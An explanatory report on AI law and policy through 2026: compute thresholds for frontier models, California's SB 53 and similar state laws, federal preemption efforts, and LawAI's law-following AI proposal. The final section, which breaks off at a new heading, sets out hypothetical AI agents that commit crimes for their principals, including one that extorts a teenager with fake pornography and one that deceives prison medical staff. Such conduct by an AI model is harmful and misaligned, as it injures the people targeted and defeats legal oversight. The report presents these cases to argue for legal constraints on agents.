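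A definition based on capabilities removes one of the steps. It stays accurate as developers become more efficient because it does not depend on how a model became capable. However, benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to design, and nobody can run them until the model exists. A law can therefore use a capability test to decide whether a company may release a model, but not whether it may train one.

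A definition could also refer to risk directly, which would let regulators exempt a capable but harmless model. But tests for risk are even less reliable than tests for capability. The 2023 executive order combined risk and capability by using a test of whether a model performed well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping amateurs make chemical weapons.

LawAI also considered a definition based on what regulators already understand. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list, and a manufacturer needs the agency's clearance before making a new one. A similar AI law would cover unfamiliar models until regulators knew what they could do. This fits the reason for regulating frontier models, which is that their abilities are hard to predict. But officials can look up a chemical's formula, and they have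 no comparable way to tell whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to count as familiar.

The number of users is a weaker guide. The EU's AI Act lists it among the factors for classifying a model. It matters for harms that grow as more people use a model, but much less for a model that can help design a weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

### Compute as a first filter

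LawAI's fullest defense of thresholds is *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, who include Winter and the compute researcher Lennart Heim. Compute is a single number that developers can work out before they start training, which gives a regulator time to act before a model exists. For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

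Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

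6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 38 percent of 10²⁶, so the model falls outside any law that uses 10²⁶ as its threshold, but it is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, they would need about 69 days to train Llama 3.1 and about six months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If a company rented that many chips for six months but reported a small training run, the regulator would have reason to question the report.

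Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Its training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all the parameters would give a figure 18 times as high. The formula also omits reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward the good attempts.

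Pistillo, Van Arsdale and their coauthors would use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and then use other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Heim set out an earlier version of his views in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues for two stages, with compute as the initial filter and tests for dangerous capabilities as the basis for rules on release.

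Cohere, which develops language models, objected in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. This is a good reason not to ban or license models on the basis of compute alone. It is a weaker objection to using compute as a filter, because a large but harmless model would pass the second stage and its developer would only have to pay for the tests. Missing a dangerous model does more damage, because a model below the threshold will not be tested at all.

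### The definitions that states enacted

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. The table compares their definitions with earlier ones.

| Measure | Compute test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, temporary definition | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
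| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact |
| SB 1047, final version | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training must cost more than $100 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Some duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training must cost more than $100 million, with a lower limit of $5 million for models distilled from a frontier model |

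LawAI's paper slightly overstates the effect of the EU threshold by treating it as sufficient to put a model in the regulated category. A developer can try to convince the Commission that its model is an exception.

Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, must publish a report when releasing a new one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer must also publish and follow a safety framework if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

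New York's RAISE Act, as passed, covered a smaller model distilled from a large one if the distillation cost more than $5 million, a useful provision that California's SB 53 lacks. Distillation takes only a small fraction of the compute needed to train the large model, so a simple compute threshold misses the smaller one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test.

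Illinois has since enacted a similar law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute groups the three states together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws. But laws with similar duties can apply to different companies, so a developer that operates nationally has to check each definition separately. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, expects legal definitions to diverge further and wants Congress to address this.

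The states also can't update their thresholds as easily as the EU can. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation when algorithms or hardware improve. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but the final law only has a state department review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

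### Most Claude models fall below the line

An update was soon needed. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan had access to the real figures, whereas public estimates had typically been too high.

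California counts later training as well as the initial run. Anthropic's figure does too, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, which backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions and thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more.

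If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law's reports, safety frameworks and incident rules concern frontier models, so they cover Anthropic's larger models and not a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety information about its models anyway, but for those below the threshold the law leaves disclosure to the company's goodwill, which it is supposed to prevent.

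LawAI had warned of this kind of failure in a 2024 paper, saying that a compute threshold could miss highly capable models as algorithms improved and that this would be a particular problem for a threshold set by statute. The test that California dropped from SB 1047 would probably have covered these models, because they perform far better than anything trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. At 10²⁵ operations, California would cover many more current models, but it would also cover Llama 3.1, which is now far behind the frontier. As efficiency improves, more new models will easily outperform old ones that used more compute, and no single threshold will be able to separate the two groups. Pistillo and colleagues' two-stage system can still work with a low threshold, but regulators would have to test and exempt more models. That makes the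 second stage, which is harder to build, much more important than it seemed in 2024.

Kaplan was writing about another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations does not. But it does not capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, including much of their ability to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

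### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed a more basic change the year before. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argued that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. American law often regulates companies this way in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A bank examiner looks at how the whole bank manages risk, and the bank remains regulated when it invents a new kind of loan.

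The Claude figures make this proposal more attractive. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can use huge amounts of it on experiments even if each finished model takes relatively little. A law that covered any company spending more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI development would apply to Anthropic no matter how efficiently it trained its next model. It could also address risks that arise before release, such as weak security for model weights or the use of an untested model inside the company.

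Choosing which companies to cover is the hard part. Revenue is easy to check but doesn't reliably indicate what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Spending on AI is a better measure, although companies have some freedom in how they classify their costs. A law using either measure would miss a small company that produced a dangerous model cheaply, for example by distilling someone else's.

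SB 53's revenue test does not address Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern. It applies only to companies that already meet the compute test, so it can only reduce the number of companies with the full set of duties. A law that covered developers with either a very large budget or a very capable model would miss fewer of them, but there would be two definitions to argue about.

California may soon cover more companies in a simpler way. In November 2026, the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A threshold would then matter less for the basic duties, but the state would probably still need one for the most expensive requirements, because testing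 every small developer as strictly as Anthropic would be wasteful.

### LawAI's comments to the California experts

The experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 published a draft report in March 2025 and invited comments. On April 8, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) responded to its discussion of scope and definitions in a comment titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Both worked at LawAI, but they stated that the opinions were their own. Other comments from LawAI staff dealt with whistleblowers and liability. The experts published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June.

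Arnold and Bernardo's first comment on scope praised the draft for recognizing that AI models and their risks vary, so different policies need different criteria for what they cover. A law against algorithmic discrimination, for example, concerns different systems from a law on catastrophic risk. The final report makes the same point, but LawAI cannot have added it, because it was already in the draft.

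Arnold and Bernardo also preferred compute thresholds to tests based on general features of developers, such as size. The June report found such tests mostly unsuitable and rated compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures if policymakers combined it with others. This agreement is evidence of influence only if the draft differed and nobody else had asked for the change. The executive order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 already used compute thresholds, so the experts had other reasons to favor them.

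The link from the report to the law is much better documented. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, and credited the experts' recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anything LawAI changed in the report could therefore have reached the statute. But the legislature only partly followed Arnold and Bernardo's advice on the two questions of scope they stressed. It used a compute threshold but added a revenue test for developers. They had also emphasized the need to keep definitions up to date, but lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to update them before passing the bill.

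SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the public, even if their employer has broken no other law. LawAI also supports such protection. But Wiener had put whistleblower protections in the bill by February 2025, before the experts published their draft and more than a month before LawAI's comments, so LawAI could at most have affected the details of those protections.

The statute's liability provisions show little sign of drawing on any outside proposal. The statute lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from developers that break its rules, but it gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue.

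## Whether the federal government can block state AI laws

Congress can override state laws on frontier AI by statute, but it had not done so as of December 2026. The president has much less power to override them. LawAI joined the dispute in May 2025, after the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It has since analyzed the Senate's versions of the moratorium, President Trump's executive order against those laws and the bills that might replace them.

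### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, valid federal law takes priority over state law. When it displaces a state law, this is called preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but they can still make zoning rules for airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage.

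Federal law also preempts a state law that conflicts with it, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In a few fields, federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to stop states from regulating the construction and operation of nuclear plants, though many other state laws still apply to the plants. A federal agency's rules can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency that power. These doctrines currently pose little threat to state AI laws because there is little federal AI law for those laws to conflict with.

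Congress can also discourage state laws by attaching conditions to federal grants. In 1984 it decided to withhold some highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition. A state can turn down a grant and keep its law, so this is not strictly preemption. The condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and the threatened loss must not be so large that the state has no real choice.

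### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws aimed at AI. The bill contained no federal rules to replace them. The main exceptions were criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology.

Republicans put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits this shortcut by excluding provisions that do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, judges whether a provision complies.

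The House had attached the moratorium to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its own computer systems. In *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, a commentary LawAI published that month, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argued that nobody could seriously call a nationwide ban on state AI laws a necessary condition of that spending.

The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, therefore used a funding condition instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) contrasts the House's direct ban with the committee's June 5 text, which would have denied federal broadband money to states that regulated AI. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. A later draft added $500 million to BEAD for states that agreed not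 to enforce their AI laws.

Marx (2025) reported on June 23, in *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium*, that the parliamentarian had accepted this approach. According to Axios (2025), the approved text described the moratorium as a "temporary pause". Weil had objected to the House version, and the new link to broadband grants largely answered that objection.

### LawAI's objections to the Senate text

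Under the new version, a state could refuse its share of the $500 million. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, showed that a state that took a small new grant could lose its whole BEAD award if it later broke the moratorium, even by accident. One subsection of the draft made only new grants depend on compliance, but the draft also amended BEAD's existing rules on taking grants back. The amended rules let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds awarded" to any state that was not in compliance, not just the new money.

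The old program was 85 times as large as the new appropriation. Divided evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, the new money would be about $9 million each, compared with about $758 million from the old program. A state that refused the new money might still have to comply with the moratorium. If Commerce took back part of the state's old grant for poor performance or waste, the state would have to comply to get that money again.

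Bullock and Arnold wrote that the power to withdraw grants "clearly and unambiguously" covered the whole $42.45 billion. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a memo they wrote for private use and LawAI later published, called this the most likely reading but not a certain one. The memo was more accurate, because a court might have refused to let Congress add a new condition to grants that states had already accepted. But The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted the more confident version.

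In the memo, Arnold and Bullock treated the threat to existing grants as the first of two violations of the Byrd Rule. The second was that private companies could probably enforce the moratorium. Their argument ran as follows:

1. To comply with the rule, the moratorium had to be a "necessary term or condition" of the new spending.
2. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could be such a condition, with the loss of the grant as the penalty.
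3. But the draft did not stop there. It declared that no state covered by the moratorium "may enforce" such a law, and courts had let companies sue states under similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act.
4. An AI company could therefore ask a federal court to block a state law, or use the moratorium as its defense if the state sued.
5. A right for companies that neither give nor receive the grant is not a term of the grant, so it does not belong in a reconciliation bill.

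This mattered because the Commerce Secretary could overlook a violation, but a company facing a fine would not. Arnold and Bullock proposed fixing the problem by adding a sentence that made the loss of new BEAD money the only penalty.

One weakness of their comparison with airlines is that the airline statute is an ordinary ban, whereas the moratorium was a condition on a grant, and the Supreme Court is reluctant to let private parties enforce such conditions. On June 26, 2025, the day Arnold and Bullock drafted the memo, the Court ruled in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood* that patients could not sue under a federal civil rights law to enforce a condition of Medicaid funding. The ruling did not settle whether a company could use the moratorium as a defense, so the second half of their fourth step is stronger than the first.

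There is no sign that the parliamentarian accepted either objection. Arnold and Bullock believed that she had not ruled on either one, though she might have noticed the problem with existing grants. Both flaws were still in the text on June 30.

### A Tennessee law under the Blackburn amendment

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and recording artists. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on an amendment that shortened the moratorium to five years and listed several kinds of "generally applicable" law that states could keep. The amendment also required that exempt laws not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

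The addition could affect laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians from unauthorized commercial use of their voices. Suppose Tennessee had accepted some of the new broadband money and then tried to enforce the act against a company that sells a voice-cloning app. The state would say that the amendment listed laws on a person's name, likeness and voice. The company would answer that a listed law still had to pass the burden test, and that this one failed because nearly all its burden falls on AI companies.

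In a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought the company would probably win. A comma separated the burden test from the list before it, which suggested that the test applied to every item, not just the last one, common law. Common law was also the item least likely to need such a test, because it is general by nature.

They were probably right about the comma, but Tennessee had a good answer on the burden. The test allowed whatever a law needed to "reasonably effectuate" its purpose. If AI tools make nearly all convincing copies of singers' voices, a law against such copies will mostly affect those tools, and the burden is proportionate to the harm. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* presents the amendment as little more than a clarification of the existing exemption.

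LawAI's more modest point, that the wording would cause years of lawsuits, is harder to dispute. Blackburn wanted to save the ELVIS Act, but under her text a judge would have decided whether it survived. Six months later, Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that nobody knew whether a court would consider the act generally applicable, and that LawAI had found no case that did much to settle the term's meaning.

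Blackburn abandoned the deal on June 30, saying that its language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Her complaint matched LawAI's analysis, but others had made it too. A statement by the consumer group Public Citizen, *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), dismissed the amendment on the day she withdrew. Even Cruz voted for removal, so the tally is little evidence of which arguments persuaded senators.

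LawAI reports that it briefed congressional staff during these weeks, that its memos circulated widely, and that it became the "go-to advisor" on subjects from BEAD funding to the lawsuits states might face. The Daily Signal article supports part of this account because it shows the BEAD analysis had reached conservative readers before the vote.

### The executive order

In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again. A draft executive order leaked on November 19, and President Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on December 11.

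Trump argued that the country needed one federal standard, and that 50 different state ones would hold back American companies competing with China. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the administration would leave state child-safety laws alone. Governors of both parties objected. Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

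DeSantis was right, and the order did not attempt to block state AI laws directly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and other agencies to pressure states through grants and federal standards. Bullock (2025) had examined these methods in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* within about a day of the leak.

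The task force's most discussed argument relies on the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not interfere too much with that trade even when Congress has not acted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act impose heavy costs on the whole country for little gain in safety.

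Bullock called this argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws the draft named. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. Bullock took the ruling's main lesson to be that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses. California and New York hold local and out-of-state AI developers to the same rules.

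Supporters of the argument prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock gave this precedent too little weight, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh counted six justices in *Ross* who still accepted the *Pike* test. But the task force would have trouble meeting that test. The law in *Pike* made a grower pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona to improve the reputation of the state's fruit, and the Court distinguished it from safety laws. To strike down the RAISE Act, a judge would have to find that New York's legislators were clearly wrong about the value of AI safety rules, which experts dispute.

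The task force could also argue that existing federal rules already preempt state AI laws. The Communications Act was the obvious candidate, but it covers telecommunications and information services, and under existing precedents AI systems are neither. Bullock cited Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who thought the Federal Communications Commission was very unlikely to succeed with this theory.

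Bullock was much less sure about grants, which he considered the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not meant for building networks, an estimated $21 billion or more. This was harsher than the moratorium, because states could not avoid the threat by refusing new money. It was also legally weaker, because Congress had not approved the condition.

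In the closest precedent, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 against the Transportation Department, which had required states to help enforce immigration law in return for its grants. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on grant conditions. Bullock thought states could plausibly make all three arguments about BEAD, but said he did not know whether they would win.

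A state might give in even if it expected to win in court. A lawsuit can take years, and a state with many rural residents and a small budget may need the money sooner. California and New York can more easily do without it. The threat would therefore work best on poorer conservative states, which had passed few of the laws the administration most disliked.

The order brought LawAI more press attention. Bullock discussed the order's effect on state legislatures with The Verge, and Arnold spoke to CNN, the Financial Times, Politico and NBC about the administration's legal authority.

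### What courts and agencies have done since

The first big test, in Colorado, ended without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 law on AI and discrimination. Governor Jared Polis then signed a weaker replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but Polis had long wanted to be rid of the old law and had even supported federal preemption for that reason.

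In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which its ban on deceptive business practices would preempt laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The theory is that state laws that punish unequal results may push developers to make their models less accurate, and so to deceive consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Bullock had noted that a policy statement generally cannot preempt anything by itself, but that companies could cite one when they ask a court to block a state law.

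At the end of November 2026, it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC would win a ruling before Congress passed a law. Bullock's doubts about the task force have held up so far. He also took the lack of company lawsuits as a sign that the task force would have little to work with, but that reasoning has held up less well because xAI then filed one.

### Bullock's plan for dividing authority

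LawAI does not oppose preemption in general. In *AI Federalism* (November 2025), Bullock argued that the federal government should ideally take the lead on frontier AI because developers sell the same models across the country. But he wanted Congress to preempt narrow categories of state law, one at a time, and only in return for real federal policy.

His reasons are partly historical. American cities were the first to regulate electric power. States began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal control while leaving retail sales to the states. Nobody in the 1880s could have planned this division, because long-distance transmission did not yet exist. If Congress had banned state laws on electricity then, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

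Bullock proposed that preemption should match the scope of the new federal rules. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety information and protected their whistleblowers, it could preempt state laws on those two subjects but not on self-driving cars. Congress could also deregulate a subject entirely, as it did with airfares, but only after deciding that neither level of government should regulate it. He suggested that preemption last only two years, since even three was longer than ChatGPT had existed.

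Bullock praised a proposal by Dean Ball, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, for defining exactly what it would preempt. The proposal would create federal transparency rules slightly stronger than the states' and, for three years, preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock thought the mental health category was far too broad, because it could include many harmless laws on local matters as well as laws on AI therapy. The proposal also fits Bullock's matching principle poorly, since a transparency rule for frontier developers does not address discriminatory pricing.

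The plan depends on bargaining as well as history. Outside reconciliation, Republicans needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate, so they had to offer something in return. If Congress blocked state laws first and promised to write federal rules later, the industry would already have what it wanted and little reason to support the rules.

Supporters of one national standard think this process is too slow and expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption that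 state laws greatly slow adoption. Bullock disputes this, arguing that most state bills fail and the vast majority of those that pass place no real burden on developers.

Kevin Frazier makes a better argument for a national standard, one that does not depend on cost. Writing in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, he objects that large states can effectively govern people who have no vote there. If California changes how a company trains its model, users in Idaho get the changed model too. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate training, but it gives little reason to stop Idaho from regulating chatbots used by its children, since a company can follow such rules in one state without changing its service elsewhere.

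The history is also less uniform than Bullock suggests. Congress passed Section 230, which blocks many state-law claims against online services, in 1996, when the commercial web was only a few years old, without first waiting for decades of experience with state regulation. His plan would also require a divided Congress to revisit AI every two years, although he thinks passing legislation is harder than ever. If Congress missed a deadline, state laws would take effect again, which is probably safer than having no rules but would give companies little certainty.

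Many defenders of state authority would accept a bargain on stricter terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow preemption of state frontier laws only after Congress set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. Even then, people would keep their right to sue under state law.

### The bills of 2026

Congress began to discuss such a bargain seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined federal transparency rules and independent audits with $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about ten times the center's budget at the time. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence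 model" for three years.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft's framework for frontier AI the best federal one so far but opposed the draft because of its preemption clause. He argued that a federal agency could write detailed rules for auditors, whereas Illinois's audit law lets developers choose and pay their auditors under vague standards. But he expected courts to judge a state law by what it does rather than by its label, so they might block a child-safety law for chatbots if a company could obey it only by retraining the model.

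*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in technology policy analyst Neil Chilson's newsletter, objects that Bullock repeatedly wrote "AI development" where the draft had "AI model development". Few companies train models, but many build products on them, and the draft expressly preserved state laws on what happens once a model is deployed. Idaho's chatbot law, one of Bullock's examples, requires disclosures, privacy tools and a procedure for users who mention suicide, all of which a company can provide without changing the model.

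The reply is right about Idaho and most state AI laws. It is less convincing about a law that a company can satisfy only through training, where, by its own account, it is not obvious how a court would rule. Bullock had said that a clear amendment limiting preemption to frontier safety laws would win over many opponents.

Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction on July 23, when they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The bill would also impose federal duties in those three areas, which comes close to the match between preemption and federal regulation that Bullock had recommended.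 But he was one of many critics of the earlier draft, and nothing public shows that his article caused the change.

The bill would also explicitly authorize the Commerce Department to suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. The department had no such procedure when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

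The bill's definition of a frontier model, like California's, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer. Federal officials could raise the threshold by rule, according to Trahan's summary, which mentions no power to lower it. If courts read the preemption clause broadly, states might be unable to regulate models below the threshold.

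On November 19 Trahan released a revised outline that would replace this clause with "floor preemption". States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does, but the act would override weaker ones. This would please many defenders of state authority but deny the industry much of what it wants, since companies would still have to comply with the strictest state's law.

It would also create legal disputes over which law is more protective. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal act but apply the requirement to fewer companies. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear who would decide such cases.

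The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the House by then, and a Democratic majority is more likely to favor a federal minimum that states can exceed. But the bill would need the signature of President Trump, whose legislative framework of March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

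## Proposals for AI that obeys laws and treaties

The laws discussed so far tell companies how to develop and release AI. LawAI's Legal Frontiers team wants the law to impose duties on AI agents too, and to require developers to build agents that comply. O'Keefe, who leads the team, first developed the idea in *Law-Following AI*, a series of forum posts from 2022. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, with Winter and Janna Tay of LawAI, set out the full proposal in a 2025 Fordham Law Review article, also titled *Law-Following AI*. They write about future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, but they expect less capable agents to raise most of the same problems.

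### Agents that break the law for their users

An AI agent that is loyal to its principal (the legal term for the person an agent acts for) may still break the law, either on the principal's orders or because a crime is the easiest way to do the job. O'Keefe and his coauthors call such an agent an "AI henchman". It would obey the law for the kind of reason a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, which is that a traffic stop could expose the drugs, and would break it whenever the expected gain to its principal exceeded the expected loss.

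In one of their examples, criminals have an agent monitor an online chat group to find people who have made money on cryptocurrency. A 16-year-old shows the group that his $1,000 has grown to more than $100,000. The agent buys data to identify him, makes fake pornography of him, and threatens to send it to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over 90 percent of the money within a day. Human criminals already do this, but an agent could target many people at once at little cost. It would also have no reason to testify against the criminals in exchange for a shorter sentence, and they could erase its memory.

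An honest user's agent might break the law too, because developers cannot yet reliably make agents do what their principals intend. Solving that problem would not stop dishonest users, and it would make their agents more reliable at committing crimes. A developer could instead give its agents moral values that users cannot override, but then the employees of a few companies would choose those values for everyone. In 2024, Google caused an outcry when it tried to make its image generator's pictures more diverse and the generator produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. O'Keefe and his coauthors consider the law a more legitimate constraint in a democracy because elected representatives make it, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

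In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, the first of the 2022 posts, a critic argued that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it while pursuing their goals. This is convincing as long as different people control different agents, because an agent that follows its owner's preferences may have no reason to respect the neighbors' property.

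### Why liability may not be enough

O'Keefe and his coauthors would keep the rules that make people pay for harm their AI agents cause. They doubt these rules are enough, because an agent's crimes may be hard to detect, victims may be unable to prove what caused their losses, and the company responsible may lack the money to pay.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that some scholars at the LawAI workshop thought insurance could weaken the incentive to be careful. They argued that an insured company has a financial reason to prevent harm only if its insurer can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it, and that insurers do not seem to have done this well in cybersecurity. Others thought courts could adapt the rules that make employers liable for their employees.

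Liability is weakest against governments. Suppose a prison warden punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops a daily medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. Now suppose the state has replaced the warden with an AI agent that does the same thing. The statute allows suits only against a "person", which the agent is not. The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and some states are almost entirely immune from lawsuits, so a prisoner there would have nobody to sue.

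A legislature could close this gap by letting victims sue the government directly, which the article also suggests. But taxpayers would pay the damages, so the officials who chose the agent would still have little reason to worry. O'Keefe and his coauthors therefore want to prevent the violation. American law already tries to do this with companies and governments. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. A would-be dictator currently needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. Loyal AI agents would remove that protection unless their designers made them refuse as well.

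### A president's unlawful order

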